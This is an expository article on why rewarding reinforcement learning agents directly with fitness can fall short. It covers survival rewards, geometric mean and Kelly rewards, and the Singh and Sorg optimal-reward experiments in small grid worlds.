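In a growing population, offspring born later make up a smaller share of the total. If the population grows by 20% a year and survival is certain, two offspring at age 1 have a value of 2/1.2 ≈ 1.67 at the parent's birth, while three offspring at age 4 have a value of 3/1.2⁴ ≈ 1.45. The smaller, earlier family therefore contributes more. In a population of constant size, the values are 2 and 3. *The rarer-sex effect* applies the same reasoning to a mother in a growing population who could have more grandchildren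 by producing more sons. If those grandchildren are born later than her daughters' children would have been, each contributes less to the ancestry of future generations.

The discount can be steep. *A Model of the Effect of Uncertainty on the C elegans L2/L2d Decision* calculates it for a small roundworm in the laboratory. The worm produces its first egg after 64.4 hours, then 5.3 eggs an hour until its sperm runs out at 327 eggs. If its descendants all reproduce on this schedule, the population doubles about every 10.3 hours. Egg production lasts nearly 62 hours, or about six doublings, so the last egg is worth roughly 1/64 as much as the first.

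Dańko and colleagues stress that r in Fisher's formula is the growth rate of the surrounding population, which can differ from that of the animal's own lineage. When limits on food or space keep the population constant, r is 0 and the value of a newborn is its expected lifetime number of offspring, with no discount for time. This number is the right measure of fitness if crowding reduces the survival of the young, or reduces births equally at all ages. The lineage's growth rate is the right measure if the population grows freely, or if crowding raises mortality equally at all ages. In some intermediate cases, neither measure works.

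An agent's discount factor, γ, could combine the effects of survival and population growth. If the probability of surviving a step is p and the population multiplies by g at each step, then γ = p/g. For example, a survival probability of 0.995 and growth of 0.5% per step give a γ of about 0.99.

In a freely growing population, an extra risk of death that falls equally on all ages reduces p and g by the same proportion, so γ does not change. Dańko and colleagues show that in this case the added risk does not change which life histories selection favours. If the population stays constant because crowding kills the young, g stays at 1, so the extra risk lowers γ and shortens the horizon. A designer who sets γ from biology therefore needs to know what limits the population as well as how often its members die.

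### Rewards for staying alive

Survival is easier to measure than reproductive value, and some simulations make it the goal. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* notes that agents in Neural MMO, a simulated world from OpenAI, learned to maximise their own survival rather than the spread of genes.

The simplest survival reward is 1 for every step the agent is alive. Without discounting, the total is the agent's lifespan, so the agent maximises its expected lifespan. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, however, a life of 500 steps has a return of 99.3 and a life of 5,000 steps has a return of 100.0, so the agent has almost no incentive to live the extra 4,500 steps.

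A long expected lifespan also differs from a high chance of surviving to a given date. An agent that always dies after 100 steps has the same expected lifespan as one with a 1% risk of death per step, but only the second can reach step 200, which it does 13% of the time.

Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, derives a reward for the second goal, the chance of surviving a given number of steps. The derivation assumes that the probability p(s) of surviving the next step depends only on the current state, is never zero, and is available to the agent or its body. Its main steps are:

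1. Choose as the objective the probability that the agent is alive at every step up to a fixed time.
2. For any one path through the states, multiply the survival probabilities p(s) along it to get the chance of surviving that path.
3. Take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum of terms log p(s).
4. Average this sum over the paths that the policy produces.

The result is an ordinary reinforcement learning objective with the reward

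rₜ = log p(sₜ)

This reward is 0 when survival is certain and negative otherwise. But step 4 averages logarithms, while the true objective is the logarithm of an average, which is at least as large:

log(probability of surviving throughout) ≥ expected sum of log p(sₜ)

The agent maximises a lower bound on the objective. Yoshida obtains the bound with a variational method, which introduces a second distribution over paths, improves it, then copies the improved policy back to the agent. The gap between the objective and the bound measures how much the agent's usual paths differ from those of agents that survive.

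Maximizing the expected log of survival probability can favor a different policy than maximizing the overall chance of survival. Suppose policy X has an even chance of leading to a path with 90% survival or one with 10% survival, while policy Y always leads to 40% survival. X gives the higher overall chance of survival, 50% against 40%, but its expected log reward is −1.20 and Y's is −0.92, so the agent will choose Y.

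The derivation adds up the reward over a fixed number of steps. If the reward instead stops at death and is not discounted, the agent loses most of its incentive to survive. An agent with a 1% risk of death per step would receive −0.01005 per step for an average of 100 steps, a total of −1.005. An agent with a 0.1% risk would live ten times as long on average and receive almost the same total, −1.0005. Over a fixed 1,000 steps, their totals would be about −10 and −1.

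Yoshida tested the reward on a three-by-three grid with one food object and one poisonous object. The agent's battery had a maximum of 100 and lost one unit per step, and food added five. Survival was most likely at a battery level of 60. The logarithm turned the survival probability into a simple penalty:

reward = −(battery − 60)² / 1000, minus a further 0.69 after eating poison

At a battery level of 50, for instance, the penalty was 0.1 and the chance of surviving the step was about 90%. The agent received no bonus for food and started with no information about which object was which. It learned with a table of values and a discount factor of 0.95.

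The trained agent's median survival time grew with training, while an agent that acted at random did not last beyond about 25 steps. The trained agent also kept its battery near 60 and ate a median of zero poisonous objects. Yoshida did not compare the reward with other survival rewards, such as 1 per step, so the test shows that agents can learn from it but not that they learn better from it than from the others. Yoshida also notes that it may not be the best reward for learning quickly.

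In the test, Yoshida chose the survival probabilities, which determined the ideal battery level. Yoshida suggests that an animal might get this information from evolution. But survival is only part of fitness, and an agent with this reward would avoid any risk it had to take to breed.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats survival as a constraint on an agent that pursues other rewards. Requiring a high probability of being alive at every future step would impose infinitely many constraints. The paper replaces them with a single requirement that the agent probably be alive at a random step, where step t is chosen with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ. The agent meets this requirement if its survival probabilities, averaged with those weights, are high enough.

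Meeting every separate requirement guarantees a high average, but an agent can have a high average and still be certain to die. In one of the paper's examples, an agent always survives until some step m and never beyond it. With γ = 0.99 and m = 500, its average is 99.3%, so it would satisfy a 99% survival requirement.

### When the average is misleading

An expected total can be a poor guide for a lineage in a changing environment, as Brandon's steady and fluctuating breeders showed. Suppose each generation is equally likely to be good or bad for the whole lineage, which multiplies by 3 in a good generation and by 0.1 in a bad one. The average multiplier is (3 + 0.1)/2 = 1.55, so the expected size grows by 55% per generation. But one good and one bad generation together multiply the lineage by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The typical multiplier per generation is the square root of 0.3, or about 0.55,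 so the lineage typically shrinks by almost half each generation.

After ten generations the expected size is about 80 times the original, but a lineage with five good and five bad generations has shrunk to 0.24% of its original size. Only 17% of lineages have grown at all. One lineage in 1,024 has had ten good generations and is 59,049 times its original size, and this outcome accounts for 72% of the expected size.

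Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, derive this kind of long-run growth rate, which Pence and Ramsey use to define fitness. The size after t generations, Nₜ, is the starting size N₀ times all the multipliers from W₁ to Wₜ, so its logarithm is a sum:

ln Nₜ = ln N₀ + ln W₁ + ln W₂ + … + ln Wₜ

If the multipliers are independent and follow the same distribution, the law of large numbers implies that the average of ln W approaches its expected value. In the example that value is (ln 3 + ln 0.1)/2 ≈ −0.60, and e^(−0.60) is again about 0.55. The 0.55 is the *geometric mean* of the multipliers, while 1.55 is their *arithmetic mean*.

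The calculation applies only if all members of the lineage have good and bad luck together. If each individual's luck were independent, a large lineage would contain lucky and unlucky members in every generation and would grow by a factor of about 1.55 per generation. The arithmetic mean therefore suits risks that individuals face separately, such as a chance encounter with a predator, and the geometric mean suits shared risks such as drought.

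Autzen and Okasha point out that the geometric mean predicts which type will eventually dominate a very large population, but it may predict badly in small populations or over short periods. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that started with 100 individuals. In one set of simulations, they kept the geometric mean at 0.95 and found that more populations survived 100 generations when growth was more variable. With a geometric mean below 1, every population dies out eventually, so the best strategy for survival depends on how far ahead one looks.

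Crewe, Gratwick and Grafen (2017), in *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, show that an arithmetic mean can still describe selection in a random environment if fitness is defined differently. They compare the reproductive value that an individual passes on to the next year, W, with the value v expected for an individual of its class, such as its age group:

fitness = (W − v) / v

An individual that does as well as expected has a fitness of 0, and one that does twice as well has a fitness of 1. Offspring are weighted by their reproductive values, which account for the effects of a changing environment and the make-up of the population. With those weights, selection depends only on expected fitness. But this result concerns changes in gene frequencies over a single year, so it does not identify the lineage that will dominate in the long run.

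### The Kelly reward

In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes and colleagues propose a reward for long-run growth, but only as future work, and they do not test it. Their main experiments use the evolutionary reward, which counts the living copies of an agent's genes. If cₜ is that count at step t, the proposed *Kelly reward* is

rₜ = log(cₜ / cₜ₋₁)

The reward is positive when the count rises, zero when it stays the same and negative when it falls. Over a life of T steps the intermediate counts cancel, leaving

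r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = log(c_T / c₀)

Suppose the count goes from 4 to 8, 24 and then 12. The Kelly rewards are log 2, log 3 and log ½, which add up to log 3 because the final count is three times the first. The Kelly reward is therefore a fitness-based reward function for a fitness function that measures the logarithm of overall growth. The evolutionary reward instead adds the counts themselves, which gives 8 + 24 + 12 = 44. If the count had stayed at 4 for two steps and then jumped to 12, that sum would have been 20, but the Kelly total would still have been log 3.

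The name comes from the Kelly criterion, a rule for gamblers and investors who bet repeatedly. The rule is to choose the bets that maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which gives the highest long-run growth. Maximising expected wealth can instead lead to bets that almost certainly end in bankruptcy, which Abrantes and colleagues compare to the extinction of a gene.

Suppose the lineage that multiplies by 3 or 0.1 can also place offspring in a safe habitat, where numbers stay constant. An agent that maximises the expected count will put all its offspring in the risky habitat, and its lineage will typically shrink by 45% per generation. The Kelly reward is highest when about 31% of the offspring are in the risky habitat. A good generation then multiplies the lineage by 1.61 and a bad one by 0.725, which gives long-run growth of about 8% per generation. Biologists call this kind of strategy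 *bet-hedging*.

Gains and losses cancel only without discounting. At γ = 0.99, an agent whose gene count doubles and then halves 100 steps later has a return of about 0.44, even though the count is back where it started. The agent would therefore be rewarded for growing early even if it later lost all of that growth.

Extinction is a harder problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Any policy with some risk of extinction has an expected return of minus infinity, so a 1% risk is scored the same as a 50% risk. In a finite population, almost every policy carries some risk. A designer could replace minus infinity with a large fixed penalty, but would then have to decide how much growth is worth a given risk of extinction.

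## Does an agent rewarded with fitness end up the fittest?

Agents rewarded with fitness did not end up the fittest in the experiments that introduced the idea. In their 2010 paper, Singh and colleagues gave identical learning agents different reward functions in two simulated worlds. In both worlds, agents that learned from fitness ended up less fit than agents with the best reward function that a search found. In one world, they did worse than agents that acted at random. Part of this result follows from the definitions alone.

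### The part that is true by definition

The optimal reward function r∗ is defined as the candidate with the highest expected fitness, so the fitness-based reward function r_F can match its expected fitness but never exceed it. No other candidate can exceed it either, including a reward for standing still, so this is not evidence against fitness in particular.

Sorg (2011) points out in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that the guarantee holds only if the designer's own measure of success is in the search set. The guarantee concerns an average over a given set of environments, so r∗ can still do worse than r_F in a particular life or in a new kind of world. It also applies only to the true optimum. A real search tests a limited number of candidates on a limited number of simulated lives, and may pick one that scored well by chance. For this reason, Singh and colleagues say only that they looked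 for good reward functions.

The experiments show how large the gap can be, and what the better reward functions look like.

### Boxes

The first experiment uses the six-by-six grid with two boxes. Fitness is the number of meals, and the agent learns by Q-learning. A candidate reward function assigns a value to each combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes, and ignores the agent's location. Only seven combinations can occur, partly because the two boxes are never half-open at once. The agent is also satiated only on the step after a meal, when the box it ate from has just opened fully.

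Singh and colleagues scored each of the 54,000 candidates at the step size and exploration rate that suited it best, so the fitness-based candidates were not stuck with settings chosen for a rival. The results are averages over 200 sampled environments. In the *constant* condition, closed boxes contain food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the *step* condition, a life lasts 20,000 steps and there is no food at all in the first half. The winners were:

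| Agent and boxes | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
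| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both conditions, the best reward function led to more meals over a lifetime than the best fitness-based one. It did much better than the best "simple" fitness-based reward function, which gives a reward of 0 for every hungry step.

The small negative rewards for hunger help the agent explore. An agent that received −0.005 at every step forever would have a return of −0.005 / (1 − 0.99) = −0.5, but the entries in its table start within 0.001 of zero, which is far too optimistic. Each action that brings no food lowers its own entry, and since the agent usually picks the action with the highest entry, it moves on to one it has tried less often. If the reward for hungry steps is 0 instead, the entries stay close to their random starting values until the first meal,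 so they don't steer the agent toward actions it has tried less. Singh and colleagues suggest this is probably why the simple reward functions did poorly.

The best reward function also rewards opening boxes. An agent that stands at a closed box and picks among its six actions at random has a one-in-six chance of opening the box, but only a one-in-36 chance of opening it and then eating in time. A fitness-based reward is positive only if the agent eats. The best reward function in the constant condition gives it 0.1 or 0.2 just for opening the box.

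The rewards for eating, which are less obvious, are 0.7 if the other box is open and 0.3 if it is closed. An agent that waits at one box until it closes will nearly always eat with the other box closed. An agent that has just come from the other box will often have left it open, since an open box has a 43% chance of staying open for eight steps. These values therefore favour running back and forth, which brings in more food than waiting in most of the environments. Agents with the best reward function ran back and forth, while those with the best fitness-based reward function mostly stayed near one box. Moving between boxes would have earned the second group more reward too, but they did not learn to do it in the time they had.

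The difference is starker in the step condition. For the first 10,000 steps, a fitness-based reward function gives a reward of −0.01 whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to open boxes. Under the best reward function, the reward for a hungry step is −0.05, or −0.01 if a box is half-open, so the agent can reduce the penalty only by opening boxes. By the time food appears, it has already learned how to reach the boxes and open them. In the 2009 paper that first reported this experiment, Singh and colleagues note that fitness under the best reward function climbs at a nearly constant rate from step 10,000. Under the fitness-based reward function, it climbs slowly at first, then faster as the agents discover that boxes now lead to food.

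Some candidate reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more often than the winning function did, but those agents ate less. Eating takes a step, so if the reward for open boxes is high enough, an agent collects more reward by leaving the food and heading for the next box.

### Food and water

The 2009 paper also has an experiment that the 2010 paper leaves out, set in the world with food and water in separate corners, where fitness counts the steps without hunger. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. The best one paid:

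- −0.05 when hungry and thirsty
- −0.01 when hungry but not thirsty
- 1.0 when thirsty but not hungry
- 0.5 when neither

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the first two values matter most. Together they penalize thirst by 0.04. Every candidate that beat the best fitness-based reward function penalized thirst, and fitness peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. Several candidates kept their agents free of thirst for far longer, but those agents spent too little time eating. A reward for something other than fitness has to be the right size, and most sizes were worse than no such reward.

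### Hidden worms

The second experiment in the 2010 paper produced the largest gap. The world is a three-by-three grid in which each row is a dead-end corridor. A worm sits at the right-hand end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can see a worm only when they are on the same square. Fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

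This agent does not use Q-learning. It builds a model of the world by counting, and estimates the probability that an action leads to a given result as

(times the action had that result in this state) / (times the agent took the action in this state)

It then computes the best plan under its model at every step, looking as far ahead as the discount factor makes worthwhile. If several actions are equally good, it picks one at random. It wrongly treats its current observation as the complete state, so it has no record of which corridors it has just checked.

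Singh and colleagues let the search combine two terms:

reward = β_F · (1 if satiated, otherwise 0) + β_c · (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this state. The second term is 0 for an action that the agent took there one step ago, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. Setting β_F = 1 and β_c = 0 gives the fitness-based reward function.

| Reward function | β_F | β_c | Mean worms eaten |
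|---|---|---|---|
| None (random action) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

The best reward function produced about 376 times the fitness of the fitness-based one. Random wandering alone finds dozens of worms in a lifetime, so practically every agent must have eaten at least one, and a mean of 1.086 then implies that more than nine in ten ate exactly one. The way the agent learns explains what happened after that first meal:

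1. Before it has eaten, no plan in its model leads to any reward. All actions look equally good, so it wanders until it comes across a worm and eats it.
2. The worm stayed in place until then, so every earlier entry into that dead end led to a worm. The model puts the chance of finding one there at 1.
3. The next worm appears in another corridor. The agent steps out of the dead end and goes back in, expecting food, and finds none.
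4. If it had entered once before, its estimate drops to 1/2, then to 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but never to 0. It has never seen a worm anywhere else, so the model gives the other corridors no chance at all.
5. Trying the same dead end again therefore remains the best plan for the rest of the agent's life, while the worm sits in a corridor that the agent never enters.

Singh and colleagues describe the model as hallucinating food. Sorg observes that the agent tends to get stuck exploring the same location.

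The second term gets the agent out of this loop. An agent that steps in and out of one dead end repeats each move every two steps, for which the best reward function gives it 0.989 × 1/2, or about 0.49, per step. A tour of all three corridors takes 16 moves, so each move gives a reward of 0.989 × 15/16, or about 0.93. The difference is roughly three times the 0.147 that the agent gets for a worm, so the agent leaves the old corridor even when it firmly predicts food there. As it travels, the moves it has just made lose value and those it has not made lately regain it, so it visits the corridors in turn. Its model of where the food is remains as bad as before. The smaller reward for eating is still necessary, because without it the agent's only reason to eat a worm would be that it had not done so lately.

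The random agent also escapes the trap because it ignores the model, but it needs about 165 steps per worm, compared with 24 for the agent with the best reward function.

### Longer lives and stronger agents

Singh and colleagues accept that the weakness of these agents matters. They say that a Q-learner with enough time in an unchanging world would reach a fitness-maximising policy even with a simple fitness-based reward function. Its lifetime fitness would still depend mostly on how quickly it learned.

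The amount of time an agent needs varies. Sorg tested Q-learners with lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps in a world where the agent can eat worms or use them to catch fish, which are worth 25 times as much. The best reward function was ahead at every length. Its lead was small for lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, but was worth about 450 fish for those of more than 40,000 steps.

More time barely helps the agent with the hidden worms when its reward is fitness-based. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) ran the same agents for 200,000 steps. Their rates per step work out to about 1.7 worms over the whole run with the fitness-based reward function, 1,200 with random action and 14,900 with the best reward function from the earlier search. The highest average in a search is partly luck, but that reward function kept its lead in these new and much longer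 runs. The agent using it ate at nearly twice its earlier rate, which neither paper explains.

Sorg and colleagues also tried a better agent, which remembers which corridors it has checked since its last meal and accounts for its uncertainty about the worm when it plans. This agent needed no bonus for exploring. Its rate of eating works out to about 23,000 worms in 200,000 steps, 50% more than the weak agent with the best reward function.

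In another version of the test, the agent could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. With a planning depth of eight or more, the fitness-based reward function produced optimal behaviour. With a depth of zero, every agent acted at random, so the reward function made no difference. A different reward function could improve on the fitness-based one only at depths in between.

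Later work has given the food-and-water result mixed support. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* used a different search method in the same world and again found reward functions that improved on the one given by the task. It lists three kinds of problem where such a search is likely to help: short lifetimes, changing worlds, and agents that must cope with many different environments, all of which are present in the step condition of the Boxes experiment.

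In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues got a different answer. They divided the task into episodes of 200 steps and trained a Q-learner for 2,000 episodes, more than five times the experience of an agent in the 2009 experiment. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best of 5,196 reward functions gave a reward of 0.5 when the agent was not hungry and −0.05 when it was, regardless of thirst. That is a fitness-based reward function by the looser definition that Singh and colleagues use. In 2009, by contrast, every improvement had needed a penalty for thirst.

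Booth and colleagues then compared 107 reward functions across four learning methods. For two of them, the neural-network methods PPO and A2C, the best reward function was the simplest form of fitness, which gives a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. A different reward function did best with the other two methods. People had designed all 107 by hand, so a wider search might have found a better one.

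The rankings of reward functions also changed with the learner. When Booth and colleagues changed the Q-learner's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A reward function that beats fitness for one agent may be of little use to a slightly different one.

### Hand-picked candidates and an unpaid search

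Singh and colleagues also designed the worlds and the candidate reward functions in ways that favoured the result. They used experiments to choose a rate of box closing at which running between boxes would beat waiting at one, and they picked the reward values to search over after trying various reward functions in the same world. For the hidden worms, they reasoned in advance that the agent would need to explore systematically and persistently, and supplied a term that rewards this, so the search only had to find the term's weight relative to eating. These choices don't undermine the claim that better reward functions than fitness exist for these agents, but the experiments give little evidence of how often a designer, or natural selection, would find one without knowing where to look.

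The comparison also leaves out the experience used in the search. At 200 lifetimes per candidate, 54,000 candidates need 10.8 million lifetimes, or 108 billion steps in the constant condition. Trying different learning settings for each candidate would add more. The winning agent starts its life with the product of all that experience, an advantage over the agent with the fitness-based reward function, which starts with almost none. Singh and colleagues deliberately ignored the search's efficiency because they wanted to show what kind of reward function would win.

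In *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012), an agent divides its own computing time between searching for a better reward function and planning with the one it has. A second agent spends all its time planning with the designer's original reward function. In a small foraging world, the agent that searched did better when both had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the second agent could plan far enough ahead to do better, and at a planning depth of 11 it acted optimally.

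Searching for a reward function also helped in the board game Othello, where looking far enough ahead is much harder. With the deepest planning that Bratman and colleagues tested, the search nearly doubled the time per decision. But the improved reward functions let the agent play well with shallower planning, and at equal computing time it won more often than its rival. The researchers add that even a search that takes a lot of computation may be worthwhile if the agent then uses the reward function for long enough.

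## Which limits of an agent make fitness a poor reward?

An agent without limits would lose nothing by taking fitness as its reward. Suppose that the agent can work out, at the start of its life, which policy has the highest expected total of r_F across the environments it might face. A policy here is any rule that maps the history so far to an action, so it can include exploring and learning. The proof is short:

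1. In every life h, the rewards of r_F add up to F(h). Under any policy, then, the expected total reward is the expected fitness.
2. The policy with the highest expected total reward therefore also has the highest expected fitness.
3. An agent with a different reward function still follows some policy, and no policy has a higher expected fitness than the one in step 2.

Sorg and colleagues offered this as a conjecture in 2010, and Sorg's thesis treats it as a consequence of the definitions. The agent in the proof needs a lot:

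- enough computation to find the best of all policies
- memory for everything in its history that matters
- correct prior beliefs about how likely each environment is
- knowledge of r_F before it has received any reward
- a return that adds up the same way as fitness, over the whole life and without discounting

An agent that lacks one of these will not necessarily do better with a different reward. As Sorg points out, an agent that is bad at maximising fitness will usually be bad at maximising other things too. A new reward helps only if the agent can pursue it well with the abilities it has and if pursuing it also brings more fitness, so which reward works depends on the particular limit.

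### Planning too few steps ahead

To study short-sighted planning, Sorg and colleagues took the grid from the hidden-worm experiment and let the agent see the worm. The agent again learns its model by counting, but plans only d steps ahead:

Q_d(s, a) = sum over s′ of T(s′ | s, a) · [r + γ · max Q_(d−1)(s′, b)], with Q₀ = 0

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the model's probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and the maximum is over the next actions b. The agent takes the action with the highest value and breaks ties at random.

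The longest trip from one worm to the next takes six moves. The agent eats on the seventh step and gets the reward on the eighth, when it is satiated. If the agent plans only three steps ahead and the worm is farther away than that, none of its plans includes a reward. Every action then has a value of 0, so the agent wanders at random until the worm is within range.

For each planning depth from 0 to 9, the researchers searched for the best mix of a reward for eating and the earlier bonus for actions the agent has not taken recently. Even an agent that plans only one step ahead can take this bonus into account, so it explores the corridors until the worm is within reach of its plan.

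At some intermediate depths, the agent with the changed reward did at least as well as a fitness-rewarded agent that planned two steps deeper. With five actions, planning two more steps means 25 times as many action sequences. At depths of eight or more, fitness is already the best reward, and the agent could eat about once every 6.3 steps. The proof assumes no discounting, and the agent still discounted by 0.99 per step, but in this world the shortest route to the worm is best with or without discounting.

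### A model that is wrong in one place

In two further worlds, the agent has unlimited planning depth but a faulty model. It predicts its own location, its hunger and the worm's location separately, each from only a few of the current variables. Such a *factored* model leaves the agent far fewer probabilities to learn, but it misses some connections between variables.

In the Dark Room world, the worm moves to the other right-hand corner each time the agent eats it. A dark room of two squares lies in the middle of the grid, and the agent's location sensor gives the same reading in both. With the fitness-based reward, the agent never learns to cross the room. It keeps going in and out on the same side because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side.

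The Windy world has a fan in the bottom middle square that always blows away from the worm. In that square, a move fails with probability 0.95 and the wind pushes the agent back. The agent's model treats the agent's next location as independent of the worm's location, so it cannot represent this wind. The agent tries to push past the fan even though the longer route around it is quicker.

Sorg and colleagues searched over rewards with three terms:

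reward = β_F · (1 if satiated, otherwise 0) + β_δ · (model error) + β_n · (novelty)

To measure model error, the agent keeps a running average of the recent differences between what happened (1 or 0) and the probability it had predicted. The error term squares these averages, so ordinary bad luck adds little. If the model correctly gives an outcome a 90% chance, the difference is +0.1 nine times in ten and −0.9 once in ten, which averages to zero. The novelty term shrinks as the agent repeats an action in the same situation. It gives the agent a reason to start building a model, since every model is bad at first.

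The results, in worms per step, are averages over 200 runs of 200,000 steps:

| Reward function | β_F | β_δ | β_n | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random action) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for Dark Room | 0.267 | −0.963 | 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found for Windy | 0.219 | −0.975 | 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
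| Rounded values | 0.25 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best agent that avoids the problem squares | – | – | – | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The best reward raised fitness about 6.5-fold in the Dark Room and 2.4-fold in the Windy world. The agent's model is still faulty, but the reward's heavy penalty for prediction errors keeps the agent out of the squares that the model gets wrong. The agent takes a longer route that passes only through squares it predicts well.

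Each reward also worked in the other world, which suggests that it is suited more to the agent's weakness than to the details of one map. But the test covered only two similar grids, and in both the agent could still reach food by taking the detour. Sorg notes that an unlimited agent would probably walk through the dark room, so the true optimum there may be higher than 0.0903. If the only food lay beyond a place the agent could not predict, the same penalty might cause it to starve.

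Sorg and colleagues also tried Acrobot, a standard task that they had not designed. A two-part arm hangs from a fixed joint, and the agent must swing its tip above a line by turning the middle joint. The agent is a Q-learner that sorts the arm's angles and speeds into bins, and its score is the number of steps it needs for 50 episodes. Rewarding the height of the tip helped at every bin resolution except the coarsest. As with planning depth, the researchers could compare improving the reward with improving the agent. Changing the reward often helped more than changing the number of bins.

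### A life too short for the best skill

Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world is a six-by-six grid with barriers, an endless supply of worms in the top right corner and fish in the bottom right. The agent can eat worms or carry one to the fish and use it as bait. A worm adds 0.04 to fitness and a fish adds 1. Eating worms is easy to learn, but fishing takes a Q-learner about 12,000 steps because it has to carry the worm all the way without eating it.

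Sorg searched for the best reward separately for each lifespan from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. Each reward function gave one value for having just eaten a fish, one for having just eaten a worm and one for neither. For the fitness-based reward used for comparison, Sorg kept the true differences between these values but chose the best constant to add to all three. The constant let the agent explore as optimistically or pessimistically as worked best.

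| Lifespan in steps | Best reward for a worm | Best reward for a fish | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Slightly positive | Zero | Eats worms |
| 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative | Eats worms |
| 26,000 or more | Strongly negative | Strongly positive | Fishes |

With a lifetime in the middle range, the agent could learn to fish but would die before the skill made up for the time spent learning it. The best reward for these lifetimes penalizes eating fish, even though the fitness function ranks fish above worms. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward is positive for fish and negative for worms, and the penalty for worms stops the agent from eating its bait on the way to fish.

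The lifespan at which switching from worms to fish becomes worthwhile depends on how long the agent takes to learn to fish. An agent that eats only worms gains at most 0.04 per step, or 1,040 in 26,000 steps. An agent that starts to fish at step 12,000 has 14,000 steps in which to match that, so it must catch a fish about every 13 steps. With the fitness-based reward, the agent takes longer to learn to fish, and switching is worthwhile only at lifespans of about 40,000 steps.

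Sorg found that the lifespan at which fishing becomes worthwhile also depends on exploration, rising with ε. With ε at 0.1 and six actions, the agent eats its bait by accident on one step in 60, so it loses about 15% of its worms on a ten-step trip. With ε at 0.5, it would lose 58%. Misjudging the lifespan can do harm, since an agent given the reward for 25,000 steps would avoid fish however long it lived.

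### Rewards and leaf evaluations

Chess programs have long dealt with shallow planning in another way. They search a few moves ahead and add an estimate of how good the final position is. This estimate, L(s), is a *leaf evaluation*, because the last states are the leaves of the search tree. The score of an H-step plan is then

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_H + γ^H·L(s_H)

In 2011, Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, proved that a change of reward can reproduce any leaf evaluation. For a step from s to s′, the new reward is

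r + γL(s′) − L(s)

Over the whole plan, the added terms cancel in pairs, as the intermediate scores do when r_F gives fitness in increments, leaving γ^H·L(s_H) − L(s₀). All plans start from s₀, so L(s₀) doesn't affect which is best, and the planner ranks them as it would with the leaf evaluation.

A leaf evaluation cannot reproduce the effect of every reward function. Take two paths, s₁ → s₂ → s₃ and s₁ → s₄ → s₃, with no reward on either. A leaf evaluation L adds γ²L(s₃) to both scores, so the paths remain tied. A reward function can break the tie by penalising the step through s₂, perhaps because that square is next to a pit.

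This freedom is useless if the planner's only fault is that it stops looking ahead too soon. If the planner averages exactly over all outcomes, correct leaf values fully make up for the short lookahead. They would also have fixed the short-sighted worm-eating agent once it had learned its model, but someone would first have had to calculate the long-run value of every state.

Rewards have the advantage when errors arise inside the search tree. The planner Sparse Sampling tries only a few random outcomes of each action, so its estimates are noisy, and picking the highest one makes the result too high. The planner UCT averages over sampled paths, and poor moves in the early paths lower the averages.

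Sorg and colleagues tested both planners in random five-by-five mazes with eight pits, using a gradient method to adjust either the rewards or the leaf values. With Sparse Sampling, freely adjusted rewards produced near-optimal behaviour at every depth tested. Leaf evaluations did worse, and even the true optimal values did worse at a depth of 3 than at a depth of 1, because sampling errors build up through the tree. UCT gave a similar result in mazes where moves never failed. The mazes were small enough to give every possible step its own reward, which would be impractical in a large world.

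### Do stronger agents gain less?

If other rewards help only by making up for an agent's limits, their advantage over fitness should disappear as agents improve, though it need not shrink steadily. An agent with a planning depth of zero gains nothing from a better reward, and in Fish-or-Bait the advantage was larger for agents with long lives than for those with short ones.

Bratman and colleagues tested agents that used some of their own computing time to search for a reward, and found that the value of searching depended on which limit was removed. In a larger foraging world, with UCT and a correct model, searching was worthwhile below about 8 milliseconds per decision. When the agent had to learn its model, more computation alone did not make up for its lack of knowledge, and searching was better at every setting they tried, partly because the new rewards made the agent explore.

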